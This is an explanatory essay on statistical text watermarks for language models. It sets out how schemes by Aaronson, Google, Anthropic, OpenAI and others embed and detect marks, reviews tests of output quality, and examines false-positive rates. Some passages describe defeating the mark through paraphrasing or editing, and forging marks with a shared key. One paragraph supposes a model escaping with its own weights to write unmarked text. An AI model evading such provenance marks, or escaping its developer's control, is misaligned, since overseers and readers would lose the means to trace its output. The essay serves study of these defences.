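# Text watermarking as an AI safety measure, and whether the major language model providers should adopt a common scheme

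## What a text watermark is and what has been proposed

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, in the words a language model produces. A program called a detector can find the pattern if it has the key, the secret number used to create it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed the idea in 2022 as a safety measure that companies could build immediately. Most of them waited until August 2026, when European law required them to mark AI-generated text.

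As of December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a text watermark. Google uses SynthID-Text for Gemini, Anthropic uses a version of the same method for Claude, and OpenAI uses textGrain for its models. The companies use separate keys, so each can recognise only its own models' text.

How text watermarks work is easier to settle than whether they make AI safer or whether the large providers should adopt a common scheme. Some of the disagreement over those two questions arises because people mean quite different things by "safer" and "common scheme".

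### How a model picks its words

Language models write in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, put the number available to OpenAI's GPT models in 2022 at about 100,000. At each step, the neural network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. Ordinary software outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the network.

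Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The words "overcast" and "grey" both have a fair chance of coming next, while "sugary" has almost none. A random number determines which of the two likely words is used, and the choice makes no difference to most readers.

This draw is also why the same prompt, entered twice, usually produces two different answers. Once an early draw differs, every later distribution depends on a different text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which leaves no random choice in which to hide a watermark. The watermark uses the randomness available at temperatures above zero.

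The amount of randomness left in a model's choice varies from one token to the next. Entropy measures this randomness, and is high when many continuations are about equally likely and near zero when only one is likely. Aaronson said on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP that a GPT model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 per cent after "The ball rolls down the". A request for the first 200 prime numbers leaves the model almost no freedom except in the spacing. A watermark can use only the places where the model had a real choice, so it can be strong in a children's story but not in a list of primes.

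Computer code falls somewhere in between. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a mark than most other writing, since a wrong symbol can break a program. But Aaronson, in the 2026 blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, told a reader that most code should have plenty of entropy. A programmer can choose variable names and whitespace, and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. The two views are compatible, because a program may offer little choice at any one token but a good deal over several hundred lines.

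### How a key leaves a pattern

The software that draws tokens needs random numbers. Normally a random number generator supplies them and nobody records them. To watermark the text, a company instead computes each number from its key and the few preceding tokens, using a formula called a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers, which look random to everyone else.

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French AI company Mistral's December 2026 account of its own watermark, compares this with coin tosses. Someone who has to announce a series of fair tosses could instead read heads and tails off a sequence generated from a secret number. Onlookers would hear about as many heads as tails, in an order they couldn't predict. A friend who knows the secret number could regenerate the sequence and compare it with the announced tosses. Twelve honest tosses would all match the sequence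 with a probability of 1 in 4,096. For 24 tosses the probability is about 1 in 17 million, which is why detectors do better on long texts. A partial match is also evidence, because honest tosses agree with the sequence in at least ten places out of twelve only about 2 per cent of the time. Changing one or two of the announced tosses therefore weakens the evidence without eliminating it.

In real text, the possible tokens are seldom equally likely and the model often has no choice, but the detector works on the same principle. It uses the key to recompute the number for each position in the text, then checks whether the tokens agree with those numbers more often than expected by chance.

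The detector can do this without knowing the prompt, because it needs the key and the few preceding tokens, which are in the text. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the probabilities behind a text depend on a prompt the detector does not have, but the detector does not need those probabilities. Aaronson replied that detection without the prompt was, in a sense, the main technical problem his scheme had solved.

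The mark doesn't push the model towards a fixed vocabulary either. Since the number changes with the preceding words, the model may choose "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next. Anthropic adds that the method would not make Claude write "nubilous", a rare synonym that Claude would hardly ever use without the watermark. Some other watermarks do make certain words more likely. A watermark that leaves the probability of any single response unchanged is called distortion-free.

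A match means only that the company's model probably wrote or edited at least part of the text at some point. Anthropic points out that a detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that its watermark contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. Aaronson has suggested that a watermark could include a few extra bits of information, such as the model version.

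### What else could show where a text came from

Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin stored in a file alongside the content, as in C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that metadata can hold more information than a watermark, but that an upload or a screenshot can remove it. Copying a paragraph out of a document also leaves the metadata behind, whereas a text watermark is in the choice of words and is copied with them.

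Post-hoc detectors such as Pangram use only a text's style to assess whether a machine wrote it. They look for patterns common in AI writing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly", and need no key or help from the model's developer.

Aaronson also considered a much cruder solution, in which OpenAI would store everything its models write and look up any suspicious text in the database. Srinivasan (2024) calls this a retrieval-based detector in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution. Aaronson worried that, because people alter the text they copy, the lookup would have to search for shared snippets, and a clever user could exploit such searches to learn what other people had been asking. He also worried that a database cannot distinguish text that only the model would have produced from text that anybody would have produced, such as a list of the first hundred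 primes. He still thought that companies should keep logs in case the police needed to establish where a text came from.

### Where the proposal came from

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent most of his career on quantum computing. In 2022, OpenAI invited him to spend a year on the theory of AI safety. He wanted a project that a company could deploy in existing systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and that could draw on theoretical computer science, but he feared that none existed. He told Filan that he took up watermarking partly because trolls on his blog had been impersonating people very convincingly, and he realized that GPT would make this much easier.

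Scott Aaronson had the idea for his watermark in the summer of 2022, and in the autumn he found a version that does not reduce the quality of the output. He described it that November in a lecture to the effective altruism club at his university, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and teachers began asking how to spot machine-written essays. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had already built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

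Aaronson told the same audience that someone could defeat the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the output. OpenAI decided against releasing the tool and did not announce a text watermark until October 2026.

Aaronson believes he was the first to propose watermarking a language model, but he never published a paper on it. Researchers at the University of Maryland independently developed and published a related method. Hiding messages in word choice is a much older practice, known as steganography, but Srinivasan observes that changing a single word can garble such a message. A statistical watermark can survive some editing because its evidence is spread over the whole text. Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Aaronson regards it as very close to his own scheme, and Anthropic built Claude's watermark on SynthID-Text.

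### Two senses of safety

The harms that Aaronson wanted to reduce in 2022 all came from people misusing a model. They included students handing in essays they did not write, a government flooding blogs with pro-war comments without needing a large staff of trolls to write them, and someone imitating another person's style to incriminate them. Aaronson argued that nearly every misuse he could think of requires the culprit to conceal that a machine wrote the text, so a watermark that makes concealment harder would work against most of them.

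That argument holds only where the harm depends on deceiving a reader. A watermark does not stop someone who asks a model how to break into a computer network and follows the instructions, since that person does not care whether the instructions are marked. Even where deception is involved, Srinivasan thinks a realistic aim is only to make evasion troublesome enough that most AI-generated content stays identifiable, and he expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

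For many researchers, "AI safety" chiefly means keeping control of AI systems that become more capable than the people who run them. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson said that such colleagues sometimes tell him they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and that term papers are beside the point. He answered that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as coming from it. When Filan pressed him on the same point in 2023, Aaronson replied that people who cannot solve the small problems of present models have little hope with a superhuman one, and that progress on the small problems is a step towards solving the large one.

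This is a fair defence of watermarking as a research topic, but a weaker one of watermarking as a way to control AI systems. Aaronson describes his scheme as a wrapper around the neural network, which it leaves untouched. The text is marked only when the company's own software draws the tokens. A model that escaped with a copy of its own parameters, or a thief who stole them, could draw tokens in the ordinary way and leave no mark. The case for the watermarks now in use therefore rests mainly on what they do about misuse, though they may also have some value in tracing what a model writes while it is still running on its developer's servers.

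### Four meanings of "common scheme"

A company can build a detector only for its own watermark. Srinivasan pointed out in 2024 that a teacher or editor checking a suspicious text would therefore have to try every company's detector in turn, and that even if all the results were negative, the text could still have come from a model whose detector they had not tried. This is the practical case for coordination, but providers could share any of four things, and sharing one does not commit them to the others.

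Under a shared duty, every provider must mark its text but may choose its own method. Europe now has roughly this rule in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. The technology news site GeekWire counted about 190 signatories to the code but only 82 to its section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

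Providers share a method when they embed their watermarks with the same algorithm. Google and Anthropic nearly do this already, since Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, but neither company can read the other's watermark because their keys differ. OpenAI and Mistral have each developed their own methods.

A shared detection service would give the teacher one place to submit the text. Each provider could run its own detector and send back only the result, so this kind of scheme would not require a shared method or key. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes OpenAI's text detector as reporting only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. For images, OpenAI has said it wants to support verification across companies.

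If providers shared a key and a watermarking method, a single detector could find every provider's mark. It could not identify whose model had written the text unless the mark also identified the provider. Anyone holding the key could also produce text that passed for another company's. In 2023, Filan asked Aaronson what would happen if OpenAI published its key and a rival firm called "ClosedAI" built a chatbot that said horrible things, then watermarked them to make them look like the output of OpenAI's model. Aaronson agreed that preventing such forgeries would require keeping the key secret. Sharing a key among competitors would allow the same forgery, and a leak at any one of them would expose them all.

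## How the watermark is put into the text, and whether quality suffers

The main text watermarks differ in how much they let the key influence each token choice, and in whether the key changes what the model writes on average. Anthropic's sentence about the weather is enough to compare them. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4.

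### Aaronson's Gumbel method

In Aaronson's method, for each candidate token, a pseudorandom function takes the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate.

Say the key gives 0.5 to "grey" and 0.7 to "overcast". Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), which is 0.315, and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), which is 0.410. The software writes "overcast", even though the model gave it the lower probability.

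The exponent makes it harder for unlikely words to win. When the number for "grey" was 0.5, "overcast" needed a number above 0.63 to win. A word with a probability of 0.001 has an exponent of 1,000, which reduces even 0.99 to about 0.00004.

The handicap gives each word exactly its original probability of being chosen. Since r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a candidate with original probability p scores below x with probability x^p, so its probability density at x is p·x^(p−1). All the other candidates score below x with probability x^(1−p), because their probabilities add up to 1−p. Multiplying this by the density gives p for every x, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives p as the probability that the candidate scores highest. Someone who does not know the key will see "grey" 60 per cent of the time, just as without a watermark.

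*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's watermark, describes the rule as a race. Each candidate runs a lane of random length at a speed equal to its probability, and the software writes whichever finishes first. The name "Gumbel" comes from an equivalent, standard statistical trick for drawing random samples.

The winning tokens tend to have high values of r, and a detector looks for this pattern. The pattern is weaker where one token is much more probable than the others. Tsur, Long and colleagues report in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that a single token has a probability above 0.5 in more than 90 per cent of next-token distributions. At most positions in a text, therefore, the key has only limited influence on which token is chosen.

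### Red and green lists

The University of Maryland method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step. The software adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green token and then draws the next token as usual. Green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would, and a detector counts them.

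Suppose the added amount doubles a green word's odds. When "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 0.6 to 0.75. When the colours are the other way round, it falls to 0.43, and when both words are the same colour it stays at 0.6. If each word is equally likely to be on either list, the average over the four cases is about 0.595, slightly below the original 0.6. A larger boost would lower it further.

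This changes the model's writing, though usually only slightly. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) says the change typically appears as a modest rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It also cites an earlier study of computer code in which fewer programs passed their tests when a watermark of this type was applied at every token. Restricting the watermark to high-entropy tokens largely removed the loss.

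### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, then uses the key to choose among them. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom value for each candidate, through a formula that Hugging Face's release announcement, *Introducing SynthID Text*, calls a g-function. The candidates then enter a knockout tournament, where the one with the higher value in each pair advances.

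A single match between two candidates shows how the watermark can preserve the model's word probabilities on average. Both draws are "grey" in 36 per cent of matches and "overcast" in 16 per cent, so the key doesn't affect the result of those matches. The other 48 per cent are between the two different words. If the key favours "grey" at this point in the text, "grey" wins all of those matches and its probability is 0.84. If the key favours "overcast", the probability of "grey" is 0.36. The key is equally likely to favour either word, so the average probability of "grey" is 0.6, which is the probability the model originally gave it.

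Adding more rounds to the tournament gives the key more influence. Google's software also has a setting that strengthens the signal by letting the average shift, which makes it behave more like a red-green list. Gemini uses the setting that preserves the average.

Google says that SynthID adjusts the probability scores of words, while Anthropic says that its version changes only the source of the randomness. These descriptions seem to conflict, but the example also shows how both can be true. The probability of "grey" changes to 0.84 or 0.36 for someone who knows the key but stays at 0.6 for everyone else.

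Anthropic says Claude's watermark belongs to the SynthID-Text family, but it has not published the exact settings. Some press coverage has confused the methods. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), by the technology blogger John Gruber, describes the watermark as using green and red lists. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or related sampling settings.

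### OpenAI's entropy budget

Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the next token. OpenAI's textGrain keeps some of the choice random by setting an entropy budget, which limits the fraction of each token's entropy that the key may remove.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the method formally. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random scores. The table has one row for each block and several equally likely columns. The software then spreads each block's probability across its row, putting more where the scores are high. Each row must add up to the block's original probability, every column must have the same total, and the overall tilt must stay within the budget. The key selects one column. Finally, the software uses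 fresh random numbers to draw a block from that column and a token from that block.

In a table with two columns, where "grey" and "overcast" each have their own block, the scores might favour "overcast" in the left column. With a budget of about 3 per cent of the entropy, "overcast" then has a probability of 0.5 if the key selects the left column and 0.3 if it selects the right. With a budget of about 63 per cent, the probabilities are 0.8 and zero. The average is 0.4 in both cases, which matches the model's original probability for "overcast". The larger budget leaves much stronger evidence of the watermark, but makes the word far more predictable to anyone holding the key.

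Sander and colleagues, whose own method competes with textGrain, found that the watermark calculation added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their implementation of textGrain and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version. They also tested textGrain with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. OpenAI's method for combining the two produced about 5 per cent fewer tokens per round. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark has a negligible effect on speed and does not increase the number of tokens a customer pays for.

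### What distortion-free means

A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's probabilities only on average over all possible keys. Aaronson's method, textGrain and the tournament method as configured in Gemini all do this for each token, but red-green lists in their original form do not.

A watermark can preserve the probability of every token and still change the probability of a whole response. The same short run of tokens often recurs, especially in code and long chains of reasoning. If the software computed the same pseudorandom numbers each time, it would tend to repeat its earlier choice. SynthID-Text can avoid this by using ordinary random numbers whenever a run recurs within a response.

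Even then, the guarantee applies to each response separately, but a company may use the same key for millions of responses. In the plain form of Aaronson's method, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. The tournament draws new candidates each time, so its answers vary, but less than unmarked answers would.

Google's researchers acknowledged this in the supplement to their *Nature* paper, warning that it could reduce the quality of a system that generates many responses and selects the best. The blogger Keyvan, who quotes the warning in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), points out that ordinary users also depend on variety. Someone who dislikes a suggested sentence and presses "retry" is more likely to get something similar. Someone who asks a question several times to see whether the answers agree may be misled, since the key has pushed them all in the same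 direction.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Keyvan reports a test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant who ran SynthID-Text on an open-weight model and asked the model five times to describe a trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened almost identically, with the narrator's heart singing or dancing at the memory. Without the watermark, three of the openings were different. Five answers to one prompt are enough to show that the effect can be noticeable, but not how large it usually is.

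Developers can reduce the repetition by adding more fresh randomness to the choice of token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses two keys to restore variety, and the later *TextSeal2* blends its keyed numbers with random noise. textGrain's budget serves the same purpose. However, *TextSeal2* proves that no distortion-free method can obtain more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from it. A company that wants more varied answers from a fixed key must therefore accept a weaker watermark.

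Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir developed a method with a stronger, cryptographic guarantee. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish its marked output from unmarked output, even given many responses. Aaronson considers this a substantial improvement on his own scheme. The guarantee also rules out any loss of quality that a practical test could detect, because such a test would distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

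### Gruber's objection

Gruber objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wants a model to choose the best word it can every time, within reasonable limits of speed and cost. If a chatbot writes "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better, he does not want to wonder whether a secret key was responsible. In his view, a watermark makes text worse by definition, because it sometimes raises the chance of an inferior word.

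Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how language models work. The unmarked text "was only ever a cloud of probabilities" until the software drew from it, so there is no perfect original for the watermark to spoil. A commenter on Aaronson's blog added that anyone who wanted the most probable word every time could set the temperature to zero. Chatbots don't usually run that way because people generally find the results worse.

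Aaronson is right about a single response from a distortion-free watermark. The key sometimes selects a worse word than an ordinary random draw would have, but it selects a better one just as often. Gruber's argument is much stronger against red-green lists, and another commenter traced his account to an online demonstration of that method. In a follow-up that Keyvan quotes, Gruber accepted that changing only the source of randomness might leave quality intact, but thought it "highly unlikely". The proof for Aaronson's method shows that it preserves the quality of a single response, but doesn't address the similarity between responses.

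Gruber also objects on principle to anything except his own needs influencing the text a model writes for him, and a proof about probabilities can't address that objection. Another of Aaronson's readers replied that AI companies already shape their models' answers for many other reasons, through their choice of training data, later training and filters. This makes watermarking less unusual than Gruber suggests, but a user could reasonably dislike all of these influences.

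### What the tests found

In the largest test, Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared ratings across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The size of the test makes a large loss of quality unlikely, but thumb ratings are a crude measure. Daring Fireball objects that hardly anybody would mark down an answer for choosing the wrong tropical fruit. The two rates were also shares of the feedback received, so they left out unrated responses. Google ran the comparison itself and published only the totals, and Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders cannot check them.

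Google also asked human raters to compare marked and unmarked answers side by side, and the raters saw no difference in quality. The news site 404 Media complained that the people making such judgements were data scientists or users who wanted a machine to write for them, rather than people who care about writing. Anthropic says that in internal tests it found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but its announcement gives no figures.

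In an independent test in 2026, Nemecek and colleagues applied the public version of SynthID-Text to two smaller open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the setting meant to be distortion-free. They could not use Claude or Gemini because outsiders cannot switch the watermark off for comparison.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark, starting from the same random seed. It then answered them again without the watermark from a different seed, which showed how much the answers would vary by chance alone. The researchers repeated the procedure on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Before starting, they set the largest difference at which they would treat marked and unmarked output as equivalent.

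| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Limits set in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in perplexity of prose | −0.3% | −0.3% | −5% to +5% |
| Judge's win rate for marked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% | 45% to 55% |
| Change in share of programs passing tests | +0.4 points | −3.1 points | −5 to +5 points |

The results for prose were reassuring. Changing the seed altered Llama's perplexity by 1.5 per cent, five times as much as adding the watermark did. The judge rated most pairs a tie, but it was a language model, so the study does not address the complaint that watermarked text has not been tested on careful readers. All the prompts were in English.

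The results for code were mixed. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8 per cent of the time with the watermark and 61.4 per cent without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent with the watermark, and changing the seed produced no comparable drop. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Llama's drop excluded zero and extended just beyond the study's five-point limit for equivalence, so the study did not establish equivalence. Nemecek and colleagues still describe the public's doubts about quality as largely disproportionate. That seems fair for prose, but a loss of three points would matter to a programmer.

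Llama's lower score is surprising, because the watermark is distortion-free. One possible explanation is that the guarantee holds on average over all keys, whereas a company or an experiment may use the same keys throughout. If a key makes a mistake more likely at some point in a program, it will do so whenever the model reaches that point again, including in several of the ten attempts. Another key might make the correct token more likely and raise the score. Repeating the experiment with many different keys would show whether the drop was due to the particular keys used.

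## How a detector decides, and how often it is wrong

A detector takes a text and a key, computes a score, and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. Unmarked text sometimes scores high by chance and marked text sometimes scores low, so every threshold produces some false positives and some misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

### Adding up the evidence

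In Aaronson's method, the key gives every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and candidates with a high r tend to be chosen. The detector recomputes r for the token at each position and adds −ln(1−r) to the score. In the weather example, "overcast" had an r of 0.7 and would add 1.20, while a token with an r of 0.99 would add 4.61.

If a person wrote the text, the choice of words is unrelated to the key, so each r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 on average. Marked tokens add more on average, but only where more than one word was plausible. When two words are equally likely, the software picks the one with the larger r, which raises the average to 1.5. With ten equally likely words, the average is 2.9. When one word is almost certain to come next, the software picks it whatever its r is, and the average stays close to 1.

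Unmarked passages of 200 tokens score 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A threshold of about 234 would wrongly flag 1 per cent of them. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, marked passages of the same length would average 300 and the detector would almost never miss one. If only one token in five offered such a choice and the rest were certain, 40 tokens would add 1.5 each and the other 160 would add 1 each, for an average of 220. The detector would then find only about one marked passage in six.

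Longer passages are easier to detect because the extra score grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. In 1,000 tokens of the same predictable writing, marked text would score 1,100 on average and unmarked text 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. The detector would find more than three quarters of these marked passages at the same false positive rate.

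A repeated phrase gets the same numbers each time, so a well-designed detector scores it only once to avoid counting one coincidence several times.

Other watermarks use the same kind of test with a different score. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the Oxford research group blog BLOPIG, explains that the simplest detector for SynthID-Text averages the values that decided the tournament. Each value is 0 or 1, and in unmarked text they behave like fair coin tosses. With m rounds and n tokens, the expected average is ½, with a standard deviation of 1/√(4mn). For 30 rounds and 200 tokens the standard deviation is 0.0065, so the detector could flag text with an average above about 0.515 at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

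OpenAI's published detector for textGrain adds up logarithms as Aaronson's does, but Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect in very predictable text. In Aaronson's method, an improbable word can be chosen only if its number is extremely close to 1, so a few improbable words can reveal the watermark to a suitable detector. In textGrain, the key chooses one of m columns in a table and can multiply a word's probability by at most m, so one word can provide only limited evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the weakness to the small number of columns, not to the entropy budget, which suggests that OpenAI could reduce the weakness without giving up the variety that the budget protects.

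### Detection rates by length and subject

OpenAI tested textGrain with a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. According to Rijo, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95 per cent of those with 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). OpenAI described the detection rates for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible, as "substantially lower".

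Nemecek and colleagues measured much lower detection rates for the public version of SynthID-Text, using the same marked answers they had used to test quality. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found 39 per cent of 200-token prose passages from both Gemma and Llama. At 400 tokens, it found 59 per cent of Gemma's and 56 per cent of Llama's.

On code, the detector was little better than guessing. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it scored the marked one higher 55 per cent of the time for Gemma and 57 per cent for Llama, where chance would give 50. For full-length prose, the figures were 78 and 82 per cent. Code left few alternative tokens for the key to select between, and between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, with fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's reaching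 200 tokens.

These results do not show that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text, because the two tests used different models and different subjects. Any watermark can leave a stronger signal when the model spreads its probabilities more widely. Nemecek and colleagues used the simple average as their detector, although Google also distributes a trained one. They set the threshold on unmarked answers from the same models, so their 1 per cent false-positive rate was not measured on human writing. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in the company's documents.

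Detection rates depend heavily on the conditions. In a later experiment, reported in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the simple average and detected SynthID-Text in 97.8 per cent of 1,000-token passages from a very small Gemma model. The passages were longer than those of Nemecek and colleagues, and small models tend to be less certain of the next word. Both differences make the watermark easier to detect.

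In a European Commission (2026) study of text marking, a technique's reliability depends partly on how consistently it works across purposes and subjects. Neither watermark does well by that standard. Readers learn very little about a detector from a single detection rate unless the company also gives the length and kind of text. OpenAI gives both for its psychology passages, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* it calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

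### Why an advertised 1 per cent may be wrong

The calculation for Aaronson's method assumes that the numbers behind an unmarked text are random. This is true if someone draws a new key for every text. In practice a company uses one key for millions of texts, and Dao and colleagues show that the false positive rate for that key can differ from the average over all keys. If 90 per cent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 per cent flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1 per cent, but a company that draws one of the worse keys will wrongly flag 10 per cent of human writing.

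To find out how often this happens, the researchers drew 1,000 keys for each of seven text detectors and tested them on large collections of unmarked documents, including web pages, court opinions, emails, scientific papers and Python code. Most collections contained 10,000 documents, and the detectors scored the first 1,000 tokens of each document. The researchers called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5 per cent of a collection when the target was 1 per cent. With so many documents, a sound key would exceed 1.5 per cent by chance less than once in a thousand times.

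With Aaronson's method, 10.4 per cent of keys were bad on ordinary web pages and up to 14.7 per cent on other collections, although the average rate over all keys was always below 1 per cent. Red-green lists did about as badly. textGrain had no bad keys on ordinary web pages and at most 4.5 per cent on any collection, but some of its keys had more than twice the advertised rate. OpenAI has not released its detector, so the researchers built their own from the company's technical report.

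Bad keys arise from common phrases. The tested version of Aaronson's method computes its numbers from the key and only one preceding token. If the key gives high numbers to the words that most often follow "the", nearly every English text will score a little too high. textGrain and SynthID-Text use the four preceding tokens, and few runs of four are common enough to have this effect. The exceptions occur in repetitive material, such as the licence notices at the top of many program files. When the researchers changed Aaronson's method to use four tokens, the share of bad keys fell from 10.4 per cent to zero on web pages and from 11 to 2.7 per cent on code. But using more tokens also makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

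A company can deal with much of this problem by testing its key on a large amount of human writing before using it. Dao and colleagues found a more serious problem in the trained detector that Google describes for SynthID-Text. No formula gives the scores this detector should produce for unmarked text, so its operator has to run it on a sample of unmarked text and choose the threshold that only 1 per cent of the sample exceeds. This calibration works only if the texts people later submit resemble the sample.

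The researchers calibrated both SynthID-Text detectors on web pages, separately for each key, then tested them on other kinds of text. The table gives the share of unmarked documents that each detector wrongly flagged, averaged over the 1,000 keys.

| Unmarked text | Trained detector | Simple average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other web pages from the same source | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 1.0% |
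| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Company emails | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| European Parliament debates | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 1.0% |

On Python code, all 1,000 keys exceeded the limit, and the worst key flagged more than 40 per cent of the files. The detectors also got worse when the researchers calibrated them on one year's web pages and tested them on pages from later years, and the trained detector declined fastest.

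The simple average did not have this problem, so the cause is the trained detector, not the watermark. Google and Anthropic have not published the details of their detection, so it is also unclear whether either uses a detector like this one. Dao and colleagues suspect so because Google's paper concentrates on it. A company would probably calibrate on more than web pages, but a mixed sample guarantees a rate of 1 per cent only for the mixture as a whole. The rate for court opinions or student essays could still be much higher.

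For watermarks whose scores do follow a known formula, the paper adopts a correction that Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2026. To promise a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the company sets the threshold as if it wanted 0.0025 per cent, or one in 40,000, which is 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent. If more than one key in 200 wrongly flagged over 0.5 per cent of texts, those keys alone would push the average across all keys above 0.0025 per cent. So at least 199 keys in 200 must wrongly flag no more than 0.5 per cent of texts. The chance of drawing a worse key and the chance of a false positive from a good one then add up to at most 1 per cent. The proof does not depend on what kind of text people submit.

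With the stricter threshold, the researchers found no bad keys for any of these methods. Detection on 1,000-token passages fell modestly, from 98.6 to 95.3 per cent for Aaronson's method and from 97.8 to 93.4 per cent for SynthID-Text with the simple average, and stayed at 99.9 per cent for textGrain.

The correction makes detection harder in short passages than in long ones. In the 200-token example, the threshold would rise from about 234 to about 263. A marked passage with an even choice at every token would still score about 300 and be easily detected, but one with such a choice only at every fifth token would almost never reach the threshold. The correction does not work for the trained SynthID-Text detector, which has no formula to start from.

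### What a flag means for a student

Suppose a university runs a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent on 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. The detector wrongly flags about 100 of them. If the university also receives 100 essays written entirely by the company's model, and the detector flags 95, more than half of the roughly 195 flags are wrong. If the model had written 1,000 essays and the detector had flagged 950, about one flag in ten would be wrong.

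Srinivasan's Brookings guide concluded that even a 1 per cent false positive rate was probably too high for education. The rate may be higher than advertised for some kinds of essay. If it matched the trained detector's rate for company emails, the university would wrongly flag more than 1,000 of its 10,000 honest students.

A second essay by the same student would provide new evidence, but running the detector again on the first would not, because the same text and key give the same score. The university could also require a much higher score. At one false positive in 40,000, it would expect to accuse one honest student in every four batches of 10,000 essays. A 1,000-word essay has about 1,300 tokens, which is long enough for a strict threshold to miss few watermarked essays if the model had reasonable freedom in its wording. This makes a watermark far more useful for whole essays than for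 a suspicious paragraph. Checking each essay against several companies' keys would increase the chance of a false positive.

### Text that a model edited or translated

These calculations treat every text as either marked or unmarked, but many texts are a mixture. When a student asks Claude to proofread an essay, Claude generates the whole essay again. Most of the time, it has no real choice because it has to copy the student's next word. According to Anthropic, as reported by the technology news site Android Authority, the watermark is present only in the corrections.

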